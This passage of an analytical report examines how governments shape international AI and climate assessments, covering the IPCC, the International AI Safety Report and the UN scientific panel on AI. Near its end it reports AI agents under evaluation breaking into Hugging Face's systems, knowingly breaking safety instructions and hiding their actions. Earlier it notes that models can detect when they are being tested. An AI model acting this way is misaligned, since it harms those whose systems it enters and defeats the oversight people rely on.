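Now suppose that the ten governments promise to share their test results on dangerous models, which none of them had planned to do, and a year later four have done it. The average score is −0.2, or 40%. If those four acted because of the promise, this statement had a greater effect than the earlier one, which changed the behaviour of only one government, even though its score is lower.

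The Kananaskis scores show a somewhat similar pattern. One of the AI promises was to "sustain" investments, which implies that members were already making them. Promises to take actions that support biodiversity and to "continue to work" with poorer countries on infrastructure both scored 100%. The lowest score, 31%, was for a promise to develop a roadmap for trade in critical minerals, with a minimum set of criteria. Like the Seoul ministers' plan for risk thresholds, the roadmap required governments to produce something new and agree on its contents.

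A few examples can't establish a rule. Members may have disagreed about minerals for reasons unrelated to how new the promise was, and a commitment on quantum computing, then a new subject for G7 leaders, scored 100%. The choice of commitments also affects the result, because the analysts score only a small share of them, focusing on those they consider priorities.

Promising something already planned can still be useful, because officials can use the promise to protect the work when money is short or a new government takes office. If Britain had considered closing its institute in 2025, the other members of the network would have noticed and asked why. If the institute then stayed open, a compliance study would record that, but could not show whether the promise had saved it.

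Better evidence would have to come from before the summit as well as after it. Researchers could record what each government had already announced or budgeted, then credit the summit only with what went beyond that. They could also compare governments that endorsed a text with similar ones that did not. This would be difficult for the AI summits because nearly every country with a large AI industry endorsed most of the texts. The Paris statement might allow such a comparison, since Britain and the United States refused to endorse it. Both still sent their institutes to the network's later meetings, alongside members that had endorsed the statement.

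## What happens when governments must approve what scientists write?

Some international reports combine the two methods. Scientists write them, but governments have a formal role. That role is largest at the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments must agree to every sentence of the summary. In the two main international reports on AI, governments help choose the people involved but don't approve the text.

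| | IPCC | International AI Safety Report | UN scientific panel on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments in choosing people | They propose the scientists | They nominate advisers, who do not write the report | The General Assembly appoints all 40 members |
| Who settles the wording | Governments, for the summary | The writers | The members |
| Time between main reports | Six to seven years | About a year | A year |

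### Line-by-line approval at the IPCC

The IPCC is a United Nations body that assesses published research on climate change. One of its assessments can involve 782 authors, 66,000 articles and almost 200,000 review comments, according to *Publics and UK parliamentarians underestimate the urgency of peaking global greenhouse gas emissions*. Few politicians will read a full assessment, so the scientists also draft a short Summary for Policymakers. Governments approve only this summary line by line.

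*Defogging Climate Change Communication*, which draws on the experience of an IPCC lead author, describes the earlier steps. Governments define the scope of the report. About 12 to 15 scientists work on each chapter and write three drafts, on which experts and then the public can comment. Review editors make sure the writers address every comment. The scientists then present the third draft to delegations from each country. The process is scientifically independent until that last stage, according to *What Can Be Learned from Experience with Scientific Advisory Committees*.

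Delegations approve the text by consensus, so any one of them can hold up a sentence. In September 2013 the hardest sentences to agree on were about the "carbon budget", the total amount of carbon dioxide that people can emit before warming passes a given limit. The idea depends on a nearly linear relationship between total emissions and temperature. If every trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide adds half a degree, a government that wants to limit further warming to half a degree has to accept that the world can emit only one trillion tonnes more, whether over 20 years or 100.

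*Changing climate change* follows the carbon budget from scientific journals into a chapter of the IPCC's report and then into the summary. China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the reference to cumulative emissions. Critics of one figure complained that it focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. This complaint was scientific, but the objectors probably had a political worry too, because accepting a fixed total raises the question of which countries have already used most of it and which may use the rest.

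The scientists who wrote the chapter had expected trouble, because review comments and rumours suggested that some governments disliked the idea of a carbon budget. They had therefore checked the support for each sentence in their chapter. The carbon budget stayed in the summary, although it was reportedly the last part that governments approved.

Governments sometimes overrule the scientists. In 2014 they removed material on countries' emissions from another IPCC summary. National emissions, like the carbon budget, matter in negotiations over who should make cuts, so delegates have a reason to dispute them that has little to do with the quality of the evidence.

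### What approval gains and what it costs

The main argument for approval is that a government cannot easily dismiss a text as the opinion of activists after its own delegates have spent days arguing over it and accepted each sentence. Governments also agree to accept IPCC reports as definitive, so they can later negotiate what to do without first arguing about the science.

This benefit depends on politicians knowing what their officials approved. According to the title of the paper on UK parliamentarians, British legislators underestimate how urgently global emissions need to peak. Britain's delegation may have understood the summary well, but members of parliament did not learn its contents as a result.

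The most serious problem is that governments can delete findings they consider inconvenient. The evidence may still be in the full report, but far fewer people read that than the summary, and readers of the summary cannot tell that something is missing.

Approval can also make the text harder to understand. According to *Defogging Climate Change Communication*, writers may respond to critical comments by avoiding clear statements. Scientific reviewers also make such comments, so governments are only partly to blame.

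Nor does all this checking guarantee accuracy. The IPCC's 2007 report wrongly predicted that the Himalayas would lose all their glaciers within 25 years.

For AI, the delay might be the biggest problem. The IPCC's assessment cycle takes six to seven years, and a similar body for biodiversity takes three, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* by Tony Oweke, who formerly represented 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI. Oweke adds that approval at the IPCC has become harder as climate change has become more politicised. A panel on AI that started work during the Bletchley summit and kept to the IPCC's schedule would publish its first assessment in about 2030.

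An invented example shows what approval might do to a finding about AI. Suppose that scientists propose this sentence:

> AI models can often tell when they are being tested, so tests may miss dangerous behaviour.

A government with a large AI industry asks for "some AI models", since nobody has studied them all. Another asks for "in certain laboratory settings". A third would like to mention that testing methods are improving. All three points are true, so the scientists have little ground for refusing them. The approved sentence reads:

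> Some AI models can, in certain laboratory settings, tell when they are being tested, although testing methods are improving.

The warning that tests may miss something has disappeared, even though nobody had to deny it.

### The International AI Safety Report: advice without a veto

The International AI Safety Report has no approval stage. A government that dislikes a sentence can ask its nominee on the advisory panel to argue against it, but neither of them can remove it.

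The nominees include both officials and academics. The list in the UK government's *International AI Safety Report*, updated in July 2025, names Canada's chief science adviser as its nominee and a university professor as Brazil's. Nominees are also supposed to promote the findings in their own countries. The British government evidently hoped to get some of the political support that approval brings without giving anyone a veto. But a nominee who promotes a report makes a much weaker commitment than a government that accepts it as definitive.

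Britain, which commissioned the report, still has a larger role than the other governments. The secretariat that supports the writers is in Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. There is no sign, however, that British officials dictated the conclusions.

Like the Singapore Consensus, the report can describe both sides of a dispute. Its rules, published by the UK government, require it to acknowledge where and why experts disagree.

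### Did the United States back the 2026 report?

Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, confirmed that the United States declined to back the 2026 edition, published in February. The United States had backed the previous edition, which was published in January 2025 and prepared almost entirely while Joe Biden was president. The change fits the Trump administration's broader distrust of international work on AI governance, but the administration's specific reasons are not known.

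The advisory panel's membership fits Bengio's account. IISD lists 28 countries that joined Britain in advising the chair, including China but not the United States.

The United States' refusal to support the report probably made little difference to its content. No government could block the report, and Bengio published it anyway. If the IPCC's rules had applied, the United States could have demanded changes in exchange for its agreement. Its absence does make the report easier for American officials to ignore, but they also lost the chance to comment on drafts that a Chinese nominee could read.

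The *Singapore Consensus* of 2025 says 33 governments backed the safety report, while Bengio and colleagues put the number at 29 national governments in its 2026 update. The two totals count different things, so the difference does not show that four governments withdrew.

The figure of 33 counts 30 countries and three international organisations: the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD. The UK government's list from July 2025 has this make-up, as does the panel in a November 2025 update to the safety report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025, *International AI Safety Report 2025*). The figure of 29 counts only countries, although Bengio and colleagues state that all three organisations again nominated someone for the 2026 edition. Counted the same way, support fell from 30 countries to 29, or from 33 members to 32, because the United States left.

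The word "governments" was therefore wrong for three of the 33, and "backed" overstated the involvement of at least one of the others. In July 2025 the British list gave Australia's entry as "Awaiting nomination", so a country could be counted before it had nominated a representative.

### The resolution that created a UN panel

The United Nations took a third approach, in which governments negotiated the rules for a scientific panel and then left the writing to the panel. In the Global Digital Compact of 2024, governments agreed to create the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Spain and Costa Rica led the negotiations on how both would work, which produced a four-page resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

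The panel's independence from governments was the most disputed subject. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a larger role in nominating experts and a loose link to the panel for giving it administrative guidance. Richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Almost everyone agreed that the panel needed protection from large technology companies.

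Public drafts show some of what changed. The table compares the second revision from June, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), with the resolution the Assembly adopted in August.

| Subject | June draft | Adopted resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts of interest | "Encourages" candidates to disclose them | "Requires" candidates to disclose them |
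| Membership | No limit for any country or employer | At most two members of the same nationality or affiliation, and no UN employees |
| Updates to the General Assembly | One a year | Up to two a year |
| Military AI | Mentioned only as outside the scope of the earlier compact | Outside the scope of the panel and the Dialogue |
| Second Dialogue | A summary by its co-chairs | The same, plus "common understandings" that governments agree on |

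Governments tightened the limit on military AI in stages. The third revision of the United Nations text excluded military uses from the scope of the resolution itself. The fourth, dated 17 July, also excluded them from the activities of the panel and the Dialogue. Governments could not edit the panel's reports, but before it had any members they had barred it from covering one of the most important uses of AI.

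Governments gave themselves no right to approve what the UN's scientific panel on AI writes. Under the General Assembly resolution, the panel is to produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, plus shorter thematic briefs when it thinks them necessary. Its co-chairs must update the Assembly and hear its views, but they don't have to act on them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025) had proposed more oversight through a separate advisory council, which the resolution does not create. The council would have reviewed the annual report and added to it, as a way of balancing independence with political legitimacy.

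The UN text also does not explain how members should settle their disagreements. At the IPCC, a plenary of all member governments decides such rules. Oweke, who helped negotiate the UN text, calls it "vague" and attributes this to political expediency, since governments could not agree on more detail.

### Two decisions in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly adopted the AI resolution by consensus, without a vote, on 26 August 2025. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, the United States demanded a vote the same morning on a different resolution, about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states, and cast the only vote against it. The United States could also have demanded a vote on the AI resolution and voted against it, but did neither.

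The choice of members was more contentious. The Inquirer reported that there were more than 2,600 candidates. Three UN bodies reviewed them: UNESCO, the International Telecommunication Union and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Secretary-General António Guterres then recommended 40, and the Assembly decided on the list as a whole in February 2026.

This time the United States asked for a recorded vote. Its representative called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The United States also complained that the selection had not been transparent. The Assembly appointed the 40 panel members by 117 votes to 2, with only the United States and Paraguay voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and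 the other 72 UN members did not vote.

Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the expert Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person managed a leading Russian state bank, which could create a conflict of interest. The vote was on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one name and accept the other 39.

The United States accepted the resolution in August and opposed the appointments six months later. The Trump administration was in office for both decisions, so a change of government cannot explain the shift. The administration may have disliked the panel all along and thought the appointments were more worth opposing than the resolution, or it may have objected only to the list of appointees. Its representative objected to the panel "as currently constituted", which fits either explanation.

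The vote also shows why decision rules matter. Under the Assembly's voting rules, one determined government could only record its opposition to the appointments, whereas it could have held them up under the IPCC's practice of consensus.

Governments appoint the panel's members, but they serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. One of them, Martha Palmer, is listed under the United States, which voted against the panel. Members can also come from industry, with a limit of two per employer, and Oweke counts four whose main jobs are at large American technology companies.

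### What the panel has published

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI released its first output, the *Preliminary Report*, on 1 July 2026. The panel's 40 members completed it in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The report covers seven areas, including AI science, the economy, human rights and child safety. The panel's main warning is that current safeguards cannot keep up with AI's growing capabilities. It adds that governments need evidence before they act, but that it may be too late by the time the evidence is clear.

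Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to make policy recommendations because they thought doing so would politicise the evidence.

During the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 21 September the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed with a more pointed brief on the incident, which it announced in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026). The brief found that three conditions for losing control of an AI system had occurred together outside a laboratory: a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it. The immediate lesson was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity,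 but the panel's deeper worry was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it warned readers not to treat uncertainty about the future as evidence that people will stay in control.

Governments probably could not have approved this brief line by line in time for it to be useful. The incident involved a leading American company, and the American government had opposed the panel's appointment. Even without a political dispute, checking each sentence with 193 governments would have taken longer than the few months between the incident and the brief. But publishing quickly had drawbacks. The panel released the text in an "advance unedited version", and Oweke points out that thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than annual reports.

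### How independent is the panel?

A week after the preliminary report appeared, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues argued in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report* (2026) that the panel had not shown that it was independent of either governments or industry. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel. They stressed that they had no evidence of improper influence, but objected that outsiders could not check for it.

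The report lists Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund as its funders but gives no amounts or conditions. It also contains no declarations of individual members' interests. The resolution requires members to disclose their interests but does not say that the public may see them, so the stronger verb that negotiators chose has not helped readers much. The secretariat's location is also a concern. Tucker and colleagues say it is in the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, although Oweke recalls that governments did not want to give the job to that office, which has policy aims of its own.

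They also criticise the panel for presenting a broad consensus when its task includes documenting disagreement. The report notes only that "no member endorses every point". That is a reasonable condition for agreement among 40 experts, but readers cannot tell which points were disputed or by how many members.

The report's contents are some evidence that governments did not control it. When the Assembly appointed the panel, China urged it to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and resources) as a "core issue". Tanner and colleagues report that in consultations before the Geneva meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. The panel discusses unequal access to AI, but its central warning is about safeguards.

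This evidence does not rule out influence from inside the panel. Tucker and colleagues found that the report's emphasis on advanced AI and catastrophic risk resembled the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members. Bengio, for example, also helps lead the International AI Safety Report and the Singapore Consensus, so the warning in all three texts that safeguards are falling behind does not represent three separate opinions.

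In February Britain asked the members to agree on rules for writing reports, using evidence and handling differences of opinion, and to publish those rules. Doing so would answer much of the criticism without giving governments any control over the findings.

### How the Global Dialogue reports its results

The panel presented its preliminary report at the first Global Dialogue, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Accounts of the meeting differ on attendance. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) gives more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states, while CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* gives more than 3,000, with delegations from 163 countries. The United States had called the creation of the meeting an overreach, but it took part at working level and sent a White House adviser to speak.

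As the resolution provides, the two co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of the meeting, and governments did not negotiate an outcome. Britain issued a similar chair's summary at Bletchley. The co-chairs released their 18-page summary on 8 September, two months after the meeting, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026).

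The co-chairs reported "emerging convergence" on four points, which the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces:

- AI has great promise for development, if countries weigh its opportunities against its risks and build their own capacity.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills still determine which countries benefit.
- Human rights, and especially the protection of children, matter at every stage of an AI system's life.
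- Nobody can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to cooperate.

The panel's central warning, that safeguards are falling behind, is not among the four points of convergence. Safety was one of the themes in Geneva, so the co-chairs may have left the warning out because they found too little agreement on safety.

Even the four points are only the co-chairs' judgement, and the one on human rights needs the most caution. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statement by the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The statements by Japan and Türkiye also left out human rights, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. Statements that omit human rights are weak evidence of convergence on them, though a country may leave a subject out of a short speech without opposing it.

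States will have to negotiate a text for the second Dialogue, which will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. The ambassadors of South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis will co-chair it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that the co-chairs must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact in September 2027.

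The resolution does not specify how governments will reach agreement. If one objection is enough to block a passage, the United States could remove a great deal of the text, as delegates can at the IPCC. If the co-chairs go ahead without the United States, the "common understandings" will lack its agreement. According to EJIL: Talk!, access to AI technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments, because it came up repeatedly and suits the UN's work on development.

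The Assembly may also decide during the 2027 review whether the panel and the Dialogue continue. Governments cannot change the wording of the panel's reports, but they could decline to renew the panel's mandate.
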